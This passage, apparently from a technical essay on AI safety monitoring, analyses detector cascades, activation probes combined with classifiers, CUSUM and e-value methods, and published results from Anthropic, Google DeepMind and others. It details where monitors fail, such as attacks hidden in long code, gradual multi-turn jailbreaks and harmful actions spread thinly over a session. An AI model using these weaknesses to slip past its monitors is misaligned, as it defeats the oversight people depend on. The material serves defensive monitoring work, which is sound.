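For face detection, Šochman and Matas dropped the alarm boundary and kept only the clearing boundary. Windows that contain a face then go through every feature, but this barely slows the detector because such windows are rare. Dropping the alarm boundary also makes the clearing rule very simple. If the operator accepts losing a share m of events to early clearing, the detector clears a case once its likelihood ratio falls below m. Every cleared sequence is then less than m times as probable for events as for harmless cases,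 so early clearing can't remove more than a share m of events, provided the estimated ratios are right.

Under this rule, faint signals slow down early clearing. If each of the small checks for code changes had a d' of 0.5, a harmless change would need an average of about 13 checks to be cleared at an accepted loss of 20%, 24 at 5%, and 37 at 1%. Halving the accepted loss always adds about 5.5 checks. If each check had a d' of 1, all these counts would be a quarter as large.

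In *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, Zhang and Viola compared published results and found that the fastest face detectors often couldn't reach very high detection rates. WaldBoost computed an average of only 13.9 of its 600 features per window, but its detection rates were measurably lower. Bourdev and Brandt's soft cascade performed very well with an average of 37.1 features, but a faster version that averaged 25 was significantly less accurate. Zhang and Viola suggest that a detector with a high detection rate has to keep ambiguous windows for longer, since some of them contain faces. They also point out that WaldBoost's estimated ratios are least reliable for the first few thresholds, where a mistake can make the detector miss faces in new images.

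Their own method relies on the fact that clearing a face early loses nothing if the complete detector would have missed it anyway. They first train the whole detector and set its final threshold, then look only at the training faces that it accepts. They set the rejection threshold after each feature to the lowest partial sum among those faces. This clears as many windows as possible without losing any training face that the complete detector would have found.

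Zhang and Viola also set stricter thresholds by requiring the detector to accept only one of the tens of slightly different windows around each face in a photograph. On a standard test of 125 photographs with 483 faces, the simpler version used an average of 35.8 of 700 features per window, and the version that keeps one window per face used 16.1. At that setting, the detector found 94.6% of faces with 51 false positives, and the stricter thresholds caused no practical loss of accuracy.

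The guarantee of no loss applies only to the training data. Zhang and Viola had about 10,000 faces, so the lowest partial sum among them was a fairly safe limit. AI monitors usually have far fewer confirmed events. If an operator set a rejection threshold at the lowest score among 52 events, the number Anthropic had for overeager actions, a new event of the same kind would have a 1 in 53 chance of scoring below it. Ten such thresholds could reject up to 19% of new events if each rejected different events. Setting each threshold slightly below the lowest score would reduce this loss but require more computation.

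### Averaging a probe with a language model

AI monitors tend to have two or three stages rather than hundreds, and some stages need far more computation than others. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They used "high-stakes" conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, where a language model's answer could lead to significant harm. Their probes read the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B while it processes the conversation. A probe adds about a millionth of the computation that a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters would need.

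McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other data sets, including medical records, mental-health posts and requests to use software tools. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. In the Gaussian model, these rates correspond to d' values of about 2.15 and 2.45. If the two monitors' errors were independent, adding their scores would raise detection to about 82%. This figure is optimistic because real monitors that read the same text probably share many errors, but it shows how much a second monitor could help even when the two are similarly good.

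Their combined system works in four steps:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The system picks the k% of conversations whose scores are closest to the median probe score.
3. The language model scores those conversations.
4. For those conversations, the final score is the average of the two scores. All others keep their probe score.

McKenzie and colleagues expect the probe to be least certain about the middle scores. They chose the median instead of a score of 0.5 because the probes consistently underestimated the stakes, so their uncertainty wasn't greatest at 0.5. They also tried sending the highest or lowest scores to the language model, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's or taking the larger of the two. Sending the middle scores and averaging the probe's score with the language model's worked most consistently. A plain cascade replaces the probe's score,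 so this result is some direct evidence for keeping that score.

For a given amount of compute, the mix usually beat either monitor alone. For example, the mix performed about as well as a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B alone, even though that model ran on only 40% of the conversations in the mix. Adding some language models that were worse than the probe still improved the result, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. But averaging the probe's scores with those of a prompted Gemma-3-1B, one of the smallest models tested, gave much worse results than the probe alone. The mix did not beat a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor that used the most compute, but it came close with a fraction of the compute.

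These comparisons used the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the test sets, so they don't show how the mix performs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Selecting conversations around the median also suits the test better than real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues balanced each data set so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, which puts the median roughly on the border between the two groups. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, nearly all the conversations around the median would be ordinary, and the language model would mostly review cases that neither monitor would have flagged. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this selection rule for deployment.

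The choice of test cases is a bigger limitation for weak signals. GPT-4o rated the stakes of every conversation from 1 to 10. To get reliable labels, McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations it rated between 4 and 7 and those where its confidence was below 8. Their manual checks agreed well with the ratings, but the filtering removed much of the middle of the scale, where signs are faint or mixed. The remaining conversations are mostly clear cases, so the test provides little evidence of how the mix would handle unclear ones. A monitor that detects 43% of clear cases at a 1% false-positive rate would presumably do worse on unclear ones.

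An operator with real traffic would need another way to decide which cases to send to the expensive monitor. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihood ratios to allocate a fixed budget between running monitors and intervening, which more than doubled recall compared with a naive baseline in a code-review setting.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

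Anthropic has tried a cascade of this kind on real traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to the written rules, or constitution, from which Anthropic generates their training examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version in which a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is

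final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log odds that the content is harmful. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.75. The classifier's negative score lowers the final score but doesn't cancel the probe's evidence. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, stage 2 can completely override stage 1.

The probe gives a new score after each token of the response and smooths the scores with a moving average, so that one odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer. An exchange that is below the threshold at first can still exceed it later, so clearing it is less final than in a soft cascade, where a rejected window is never scored again.

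Such a probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then treat a harmless beginning as harmless, while training still heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

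In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the combined score cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. Some of the 500 may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The share of real attempts that the system caught in this traffic is unknown.

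Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including a last-generation system that checks the user's input and the model's output separately, an exchange classifier that reads both together, and a plain cascade that puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. To measure robustness, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for ways past each system. A method they found counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of eight test questions.

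| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | Refusals in production | High-risk discoveries | Test queries | Discoveries per 1,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Plain cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

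The saving in computation is the most reliable result, and the formula for a cascade's average computation explains most of it. In the plain cascade, stage 1 used about a third as much computation as stage 2 and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a stage 2 run, and stage 1 accounted for 77% of it. A probe uses almost no computation, so the new system averages about 0.055 of a stage 2 run, roughly an eighth as much as the plain cascade. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

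Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% measured for the original system in 2025 to 0.05% for the new one. Compared with the 0.073% for the last-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third. The plain cascade and the exchange classifier both refused less often than the new system.

The robustness figures are much less certain, because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. If the new system were exactly as easy to get past as the plain cascade, it would still account for one or none of their six combined discoveries about half the time, given these numbers of queries. Even against the last-generation system, chance alone would produce a result this good about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards before testing the last two. The new system's higher refusal rate also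 makes it harder to compare with the plain cascade, since a looser threshold catches more events even if the detector is no better.

Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other. They tested combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. The probe alone did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller external classifier. Averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier missed far fewer harmful exchanges than either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though it needed more computation.

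The likely reason is that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them learned from the same kind of data. Lower correlation can help a lot at strict thresholds. Suppose two detectors each have a d' of 2, so that each catches 14% of events at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adding their scores would catch 16% at the same rate if their correlation were 0.8, and 24% if it were 0.4. These correlations are invented. Cunningham and colleagues measured theirs only on attempts to get past the system, so they don't show how often the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges, which also matters and could follow a different pattern.

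Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same test set they used to measure performance, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new data. The bias is probably small for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, because there was only one weight to choose and equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones. They don't explain how they chose the production system's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but these are also close to equal.

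In the same test, a cascade that ran the external classifier only when the probe's score was high did better than the external classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. Escalating so few exchanges works only because the probe recognises this kind of content well. In the Gaussian model, a probe that escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges also escalates 92% of events if its d' is 3, but only 27% if its d' is 1.

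## Weak signals spread over time

Some harmful behaviour is visible only across many actions or exchanges. A coding assistant might widen a database query, save the results to a temporary folder, compress the folder, and an hour later add an upload to a deployment script. Each action has an ordinary explanation, but together they send customer records to a stranger. A conversation can also move gradually from how programs store passwords to how to steal them from a particular company.

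### Checking each step separately

A monitor that judges each step separately can raise too many false alarms and still miss most of these events. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a harmless session of 200 actions would have an average of 0.8 false alarms. If the errors were independent, 55% of such sessions would have at least one (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). False alarms probably cluster in unusual sessions, which would lower that percentage but not the average.

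To keep false alarms to 1% of such sessions, an operator can allow a false-positive rate of only 0.005% per action. For the coding monitor, whose harmless scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold must then be 69. Suppose the last 30 actions of a session are harmful, and each scores 10 points higher on average than a harmless one. Each has about a 0.2% chance of exceeding 69, so the monitor catches only 6% of these sessions.

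Adding up just the last 30 scores would give a combined d' of √30, or 5.5, which is enough to catch nearly all of them. But the operator doesn't know when the harmful actions begin. Adding up all 200 scores includes the noise from 170 harmless actions, which lowers d' to 30/√200, or 2.1, and the share caught to 42%.

### The CUSUM procedure

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, for quality control in factories. His cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of log likelihood ratios that can never fall below zero:

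Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Lₜ)

Here Lₜ is the likelihood ratio of step t, and the total S starts at 0. The procedure raises an alarm when S reaches a level b. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the log likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the total stays near zero until the change and then climbs. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, the limit at zero keeps old evidence of normal behaviour from masking a recent change. Wald's sequential test would stop at its lower boundary and accept that behaviour is normal, whereas CUSUM continues monitoring.

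For the coding monitor, with a d' of 1, the log likelihood ratio is (score − 35)/10. We can skip the division and add score − 35 at each step, with an alarm level of 50 points:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 28 | 41 | 27 | 44 | 38 | 49 | 33 | 46 | 42 | 47 |
| Score − 35 | −7 | 6 | −8 | 9 | 3 | 14 | −2 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
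| Running total | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 26 | 24 | 35 | 42 | 54 |

The tenth action sets off the alarm, although no action scores above 49. The total also shows roughly when the change happened. Lecture notes from Linköping University (2005) use the total's last reset to zero as the estimate, so a reviewer here would start reading at action 4.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The next table, based on a standard approximation, shows the average number of harmless actions before a false alarm and the average number of harmful actions before a true alarm. The last column is for a single-action threshold with the same false alarm rate.

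| Alarm level | Harmless actions per false alarm | Harmful actions before alarm, CUSUM | Harmful actions before alarm, single-action threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 120 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 | 340 | 8 | 25 |
| 50 | 940 | 10 | 52 |
| 60 | 2,600 | 12 | 110 |
| 80 | 19,000 | 16 | 500 |

Raising the alarm threshold by 10 points makes false alarms almost three times as rare and delays detection by only two actions. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule that, for a threshold b in natural-log units, the average time to a false alarm grows in proportion to eᵇ, while the delay is roughly b/D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio of a step after the change. In the Gaussian model D is d'²/2, so halving the signal strength d' makes the delay up to four times as long.

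At an alarm level of 80, CUSUM raises a false alarm in about 1% of harmless 200-action sessions. It catches about 93% of the sessions with 30 harmful actions at the end, compared with 6% for checking each action and 42% for adding everything up.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging such procedures by their worst-case average delay, for a given average time to a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, reports that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this criterion. It is exactly optimal if the operator knows the distribution of scores after the change, according to *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025).

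Operators of AI monitors don't know that distribution, but a wrong guess doesn't delay detection much. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explains that CUSUM should subtract a value halfway between the harmless average and the average after the change. Suppose harmful actions raise scores by only 5 points, but the operator planned for 10. With the alarm level at 50, detection takes about 38 actions on average. A CUSUM designed for 5 points would take 31 at the same false-alarm rate, and a single-action threshold would take about 200.

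Harmless sessions with raised scores are a bigger problem. If a legitimate project involves odd-looking commands that average 40 points, CUSUM raises an alarm after about ten actions, just as it would for a harmful session. The operator can instead measure scores against each project's own average, but that average has to come from a period when nothing was wrong.

### Pooling scores over a long text

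The same choice arises on a smaller scale in monitors that read text. An activation probe scores every token, but the operator needs a single score for the whole text. The simplest rules take the mean or the maximum of the token scores. A third rule averages the scores over every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these rolling means.

The table shows these rules applied to 200 scores, with independent noise and a 1% false-positive rate for the whole text. The figures for rolling means and CUSUM are approximate.

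| Rule | Last 30 scores raised by one standard deviation | One score raised by four standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 42% | 2% |
| Maximum | 6% | 55% |
| Highest rolling mean of ten | 80% | 4% |
| CUSUM | 93% | 4% |

A rolling mean works best when the window is about as long as the signal. A window of 30 would catch about 98% of the events in the first column. The rules that average or accumulate all work poorly against a single sharp spike, so an operator who expects both kinds of event could run a maximum alongside CUSUM.

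These comparisons reset each threshold for a text of 200 scores. Real inputs vary widely in length, and a threshold that suits short texts can fail on long ones. Suppose a monitor that uses the maximum score wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts of 10,000 tokens. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens has 90 times as many chances to exceed the same threshold, so with independent noise the false alarm rate would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. A monitor that uses the mean score can miss a harmful request of 1,000 tokens in the longer text, because the request makes up about 0.1% of the text and hardly changes the mean.

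### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The study covers only users' messages, not Gemini's replies.

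The harmless test inputs were short everyday prompts, long prompts full of computer code that averaged over 900,000 tokens, short security questions that resemble attacks, and multi-turn conversations about security. The attacks were short requests, requests placed within large amounts of code, multi-turn conversations that began innocently and became explicitly malicious, and two sets of disguised requests.

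Training used 3,175 examples, including only 41 multi-turn attacks and no long prompts. Kramár and colleagues left out long prompts because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts only, so the long and multi-turn tests show how the thresholds perform on inputs they weren't set for.

They chose the thresholds to minimize a weighted average of error rates. False positives on everyday traffic had a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2. This reflects how rare attacks are, and how much more acceptable it is to flag a question about hacking than a request to fix a spreadsheet. The published overall errors don't quite match these weights. For the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weights and the published rates give about 3.1% instead of the reported 2.0%. The separate error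 rates are therefore more informative:

| Method | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn chats flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of linear scores | 0.5% | 99% | 8% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 88% | 3% | 36% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 14% | 2% | 75% | 5% |
| Maximum, from an attention probe | 44% | 0% | 70% | 3% |
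| Maximum, 20 heads | 82% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| Rolling attention, then maximum | 1% | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13% | 13% | 21% |

An attention probe takes a weighted mean, with weights it learns from the activations. The probe adds up the results of its "heads", which are separate scoring functions. Rolling attention computes the weighted mean within every window of ten tokens, then takes the highest.

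The mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones, so it could detect an attack, but rarely when a lot of code surrounded it. The 20-head maximum raised too many false alarms on long prompts, flagging 82% of long harmless prompts compared with 1.1% of short everyday ones. Rolling attention handled length much better. It flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts and 1.2% of long ones, and missed 3% of long attacks.

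The 82% is an extreme result. Among other probes that took a maximum, one with fewer heads flagged 8% of long harmless inputs, and one trained with rolling attention but using a maximum at test time flagged 2%. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, especially for probes that took a maximum. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the run that did best on the short validation prompts, but performance on short prompts is a poor guide to performance on long ones.

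Training on long prompts is another remedy. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. The main benefit of a better pooling rule was avoiding the cost of that training.

Multi-turn attacks were harder for nearly every method to detect. Of the 16 methods tested, 13 missed between 13.5% and 36% of them, and the linear mean missed 63%. The other two missed only 3% and 5%, but they flagged 70% and 75% of the harmless conversations. In the Gaussian model, their d' on multi-turn conversations is about 1.4 and 0.9, compared with 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they caught more attacks by flagging more conversations of both kinds. These estimates are rough. The published percentages imply that the test had 259 multi-turn attacks and only 61 harmless conversations, so each harmless conversation changes a false-positive rate by 1.6 percentage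 points.

Multi-turn attacks may be hard to detect because the evidence lies partly in how the turns relate to each other, which a pooling rule can't recover if no single stretch of text has a high score. The probes had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from, but that is a less likely explanation because the prompted Gemini models needed no such training and still missed 14% to 27% of attacks. The test was easier than some real cases would be, because its synthetic attacks all became explicit by the end. Kramár and colleagues didn't examine whether a monitor could raise the alarm partway through.

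They also built a two-threshold cascade, which sent a request to a prompted Gemini model only when the probe's score fell between the two thresholds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best setting escalated about 8% of requests according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix.

Escalating more requests than this raised the error again. The language model's verdict replaces the probe's, so escalation adds an error whenever the probe is right and the language model is wrong. This apparently happened more often once the cascade also escalated requests with confident probe scores. Averaging the two scores, as McKenzie and colleagues did, might avoid some of these errors, but the Gemini study didn't test it.

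The advantage over Flash is uncertain because the uncertainty intervals overlapped for most settings. Kramár and colleagues also traced the curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it would on new requests. The cost saving is much clearer. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

### Setting a threshold for a whole sequence

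Some monitors have to act while a model is still writing. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues studied a very simple one, the CRC Monitor. A separate model, the verifier, gives a safety score after every step, and the monitor stops the output the first time a score falls below a threshold. Low scores mean danger, so this is a maximum rule with the scale reversed.

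The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a method that limits the average error rate without assuming any particular shape for the scores. The operator collects n safe outputs and notes the lowest score in each. The threshold is then the highest one that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of these outputs that the monitor would wrongly stop, and ε is the false-positive rate the operator accepts. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the monitor may stop at most four. The extra 1 allows for the next output. If it resembles the others, its lowest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so its chance of being one of the five lowest is 5%.

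The method counts whole outputs, so it already accounts for false alarms that accumulate over many steps. It can also limit misses if the operator applies the same formula to known events. With 52 known events and a 10% limit on misses, the threshold could miss at most four of them, but the operator would have to accept however many false alarms result.

The guarantee holds on average across possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too loose. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that meets the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but such guarantees need more data. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1%, an operator needs at least 299 harmless outputs, because a smaller sample could too easily contain no false alarms by luck even if the true rate were higher. For a rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995.

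### Adding up evidence with e-values

Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores. E-valuator relies on e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing is wrong. A likelihood ratio is one example. In the first table of coding actions, log deletions, permission changes, large downloads and routine edits had likelihood ratios of 13, 5, 2 and 0.67. Weighted by how often each action occurs in harmless sessions, these ratios average 0.13 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.60 = 1.

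Independent e-values can also be multiplied, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes, which makes them convenient for sequences. The product is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, however long the gambler bets. This is Ville's inequality, and it means that an alarm raised when the product reaches 1/α has a false-positive rate of at most α over the whole sequence.

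Suppose an assistant changes permissions, downloads a large file, makes a routine edit and deletes a log. The running product is 5 after the permission change, 10 after the download, 6.7 after the edit and 87 after the deletion. A second permission change raises it to 433, above the alarm level of 100.

Unlike CUSUM, this product doesn't reset. Twenty routine edits would reduce the gambler's dollar to $0.0003, and a later run of suspicious actions would first have to make up that loss. But the limit on false alarms holds for a sequence of any length, whereas CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

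*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect when an AI agent is heading for a wrong answer. At each step, a logistic regression takes all the scores so far and estimates how much more probable they are in failed runs than in successful ones. The steps therefore don't have to be independent, and the regression can learn to give later scores more weight.

The ratios are estimates, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees a limit on the false-positive rate. The recommended version of e-valuator records the highest value that each successful calibration run reaches and sets the threshold from these peaks, much as conformal risk control does.

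### Does the history of scores help?

The two papers report different gains from using e-valuator instead of a single threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues found a large gain. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with an allowed false-positive rate of 40%, e-valuator caught 78% of failed runs, while a calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught 36%.

E-valuator wrongly stopped 31% of successful runs and the single threshold 12%, so the comparison isn't at equal false-alarm rates. The history of scores still seems to have helped, because d' in the Gaussian model is about 1.3 for e-valuator and 0.8 for the single threshold.

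Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two methods. They tested both on mathematical solutions written by two models and on two sets of harmful content. FineHarm contains single exchanges, while Anthropic's red-teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. Most of the results are in graphs, but *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the paper, gives approximate figures for a false-positive limit of 20%. The last two columns of the table show how much of the output, on average, the monitor let through before stopping it.

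| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Stopped by CRC Monitor after | Stopped by e-valuator after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

E-valuator caught far more in the red-teaming conversations, which are the closest to the gradual events in this section. It helped least on FineHarm, where the verifier had trained on the same kind of data and could detect harm immediately. This fits the theory that accumulating evidence helps most when each step gives a weak signal, although the red-teaming conversations are only one data set.

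The CRC Monitor's alarms come earlier on average partly because of which outputs it catches. Each monitor's average includes only the outputs it stopped, and the extra ones that e-valuator caught may have become recognisable late. A fairer test would compare alarm times on the outputs that both monitors stopped.

A single threshold may also do well because the verifier in the maths and red-teaming tests reads everything up to the current step, so a late score can reflect early signs. Adding these scores together, as CUSUM does for independent steps, would count the same evidence several times. E-valuator avoids this by learning how the scores depend on one another.

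False-positive limits of 20% and 40% are far too high for most AI monitors, and there is less evidence about stricter limits. At limits of 5% and 10%, the version of e-valuator that relies directly on Ville's inequality produced more false positives than allowed on Mistral's solutions. Gao cites PrefixGuard, which monitors agents as they work, as another case in which good ranking didn't ensure useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

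The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule for using them. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with a signal that takes almost no extra compute, the probability Mistral gave to its least likely token in each step. At a false-positive limit of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%, whichever monitor they used.

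## Where AI monitors depart from the textbook detector

The calculations so far assume that a monitor gives finely graded scores, that only the operator changes its threshold, and that events look the same after deployment as they did in testing. AI monitors often break these assumptions, with different effects on cascades and combined detectors.

### Scores that bunch at a few values

Suppose the language-model reviewer states its suspicion as a number from 0 to 100, but only ever uses four values:

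| Stated suspicion | Among harmless actions | Among harmful actions | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.5% | 15% | 30 |
| 80 | 2.5% | 25% | 10 |
| 20 | 7% | 20% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |

The reviewer can run only at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 3% or 10%. An operator who can accept 1% must either flag only actions scored in the 90s, which catches 15% of harmful actions, or also flag a random fifth of those scored in the 80s, which catches 20%.

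A second monitor with finer scores largely solves this. If the command monitor (d' of 1, independent errors) runs first and escalates a third of harmless actions, the operator can flag scores in both the 80s and the 90s at an overall false alarm rate of 1%. This cascade catches 29%, and a combined detector with the same two scores catches 31%. The problem is worse when the coarse model runs first, because the operator can then escalate only 0.5%, 3%, 10% or all of the harmless actions, however many stage 2 can review.

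Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested coarse scores in a cascade for Khan Academy, an educational platform. Small language models judged whether students had shown they understood a point in mathematics, and stated the probability that each judgment was correct. If the probability was below a threshold, a large model from the same company as the small one made the judgment instead. The test had 2,100 judgments, each labeled by three human experts. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

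| Small model | Distinct confidence values | Area under the ROC curve | Escalated | Agreement, cascade | Agreement, large model alone | Cost saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.678 | 13% | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The area measures how well the stated confidence separates correct judgments from wrong ones. Gemini's confidence averaged 0.99 when the experts agreed and 0.98 when they didn't, and its cascade fell short of the large model at every threshold. The other two cascades had no statistically detectable loss. Haiku's 13 confidence values separated right from wrong better than GPT's 36, so more values aren't always better.

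On the 213 judgments where the experts disagreed, which come closest to weak signals, the area fell to 0.62 for Haiku and 0.51 for Gemini. Some of this drop reflects doubtful labels. Burleigh's cascade also escalates uncertain judgments whether positive or negative, as the two-threshold design does, and a quarter of its cases were positive. Its results therefore don't show how stated confidence performs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

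A verdict's token probability is usually a finer score, but operators can't always get it. According to Burleigh, Anthropic's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, and OpenAI's provides them only when reasoning is off.

These probabilities can also mislead. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models, before and after post-training, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same verdict on more than 95% of the texts. The log odds behind the verdicts still varied, but sometimes in the wrong direction. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper texts, so it tended to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing.

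No threshold can correct a score with a negative d'. A combined detector could learn a negative weight for that score, but the sign of d' may change on other data. Post-trained OLMo 2, for example, had a d' of −0.45 on newspaper texts and +0.28 on chat messages.

A monitor's detection rate also depends on how much its scores vary among events compared with non-events. In Cacioli's experiments with three small models answering trivia questions, the log probabilities of correct answers varied more than those of wrong ones. For the two instruction-tuned models, the standard deviation for wrong answers was roughly 0.6 times that for correct ones. Suppose a monitor with this ratio flags low-probability answers and has an area under the ROC curve of 0.76. In the Gaussian model, it catches only 0.6% of wrong answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 9% if the spreads were equal. If the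 ratio were reversed, so that wrong answers varied more, it would catch 28%.

### Prompts and models that move the threshold

An instruction such as "err on the side of blocking", which Claude Code's auto mode gives its first stage, acts as a threshold written in words. To measure its effect, an operator can calculate d' along with the criterion, c, which is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two distributions:

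c = −½ × (Φ⁻¹(detection rate) + Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses this measure to study when language models act. A positive c means that the monitor leans towards not flagging, and a negative c means that it leans towards flagging. Suppose a new prompt raises a monitor's detection rate from 64% to 84% and its false-positive rate from 5% to 16%. Its d' stays at 2, while c falls from 0.64 to 0. If the monitor gave graded scores, the operator could have obtained the same result by keeping the old prompt and lowering the threshold.

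Text that isn't an instruction can also move the threshold. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and in each case a customer review in the prompt revealed it. The models rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when there was no account of how the assistant had checked its work. With a detailed account, they rejected 60%, and the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.59.

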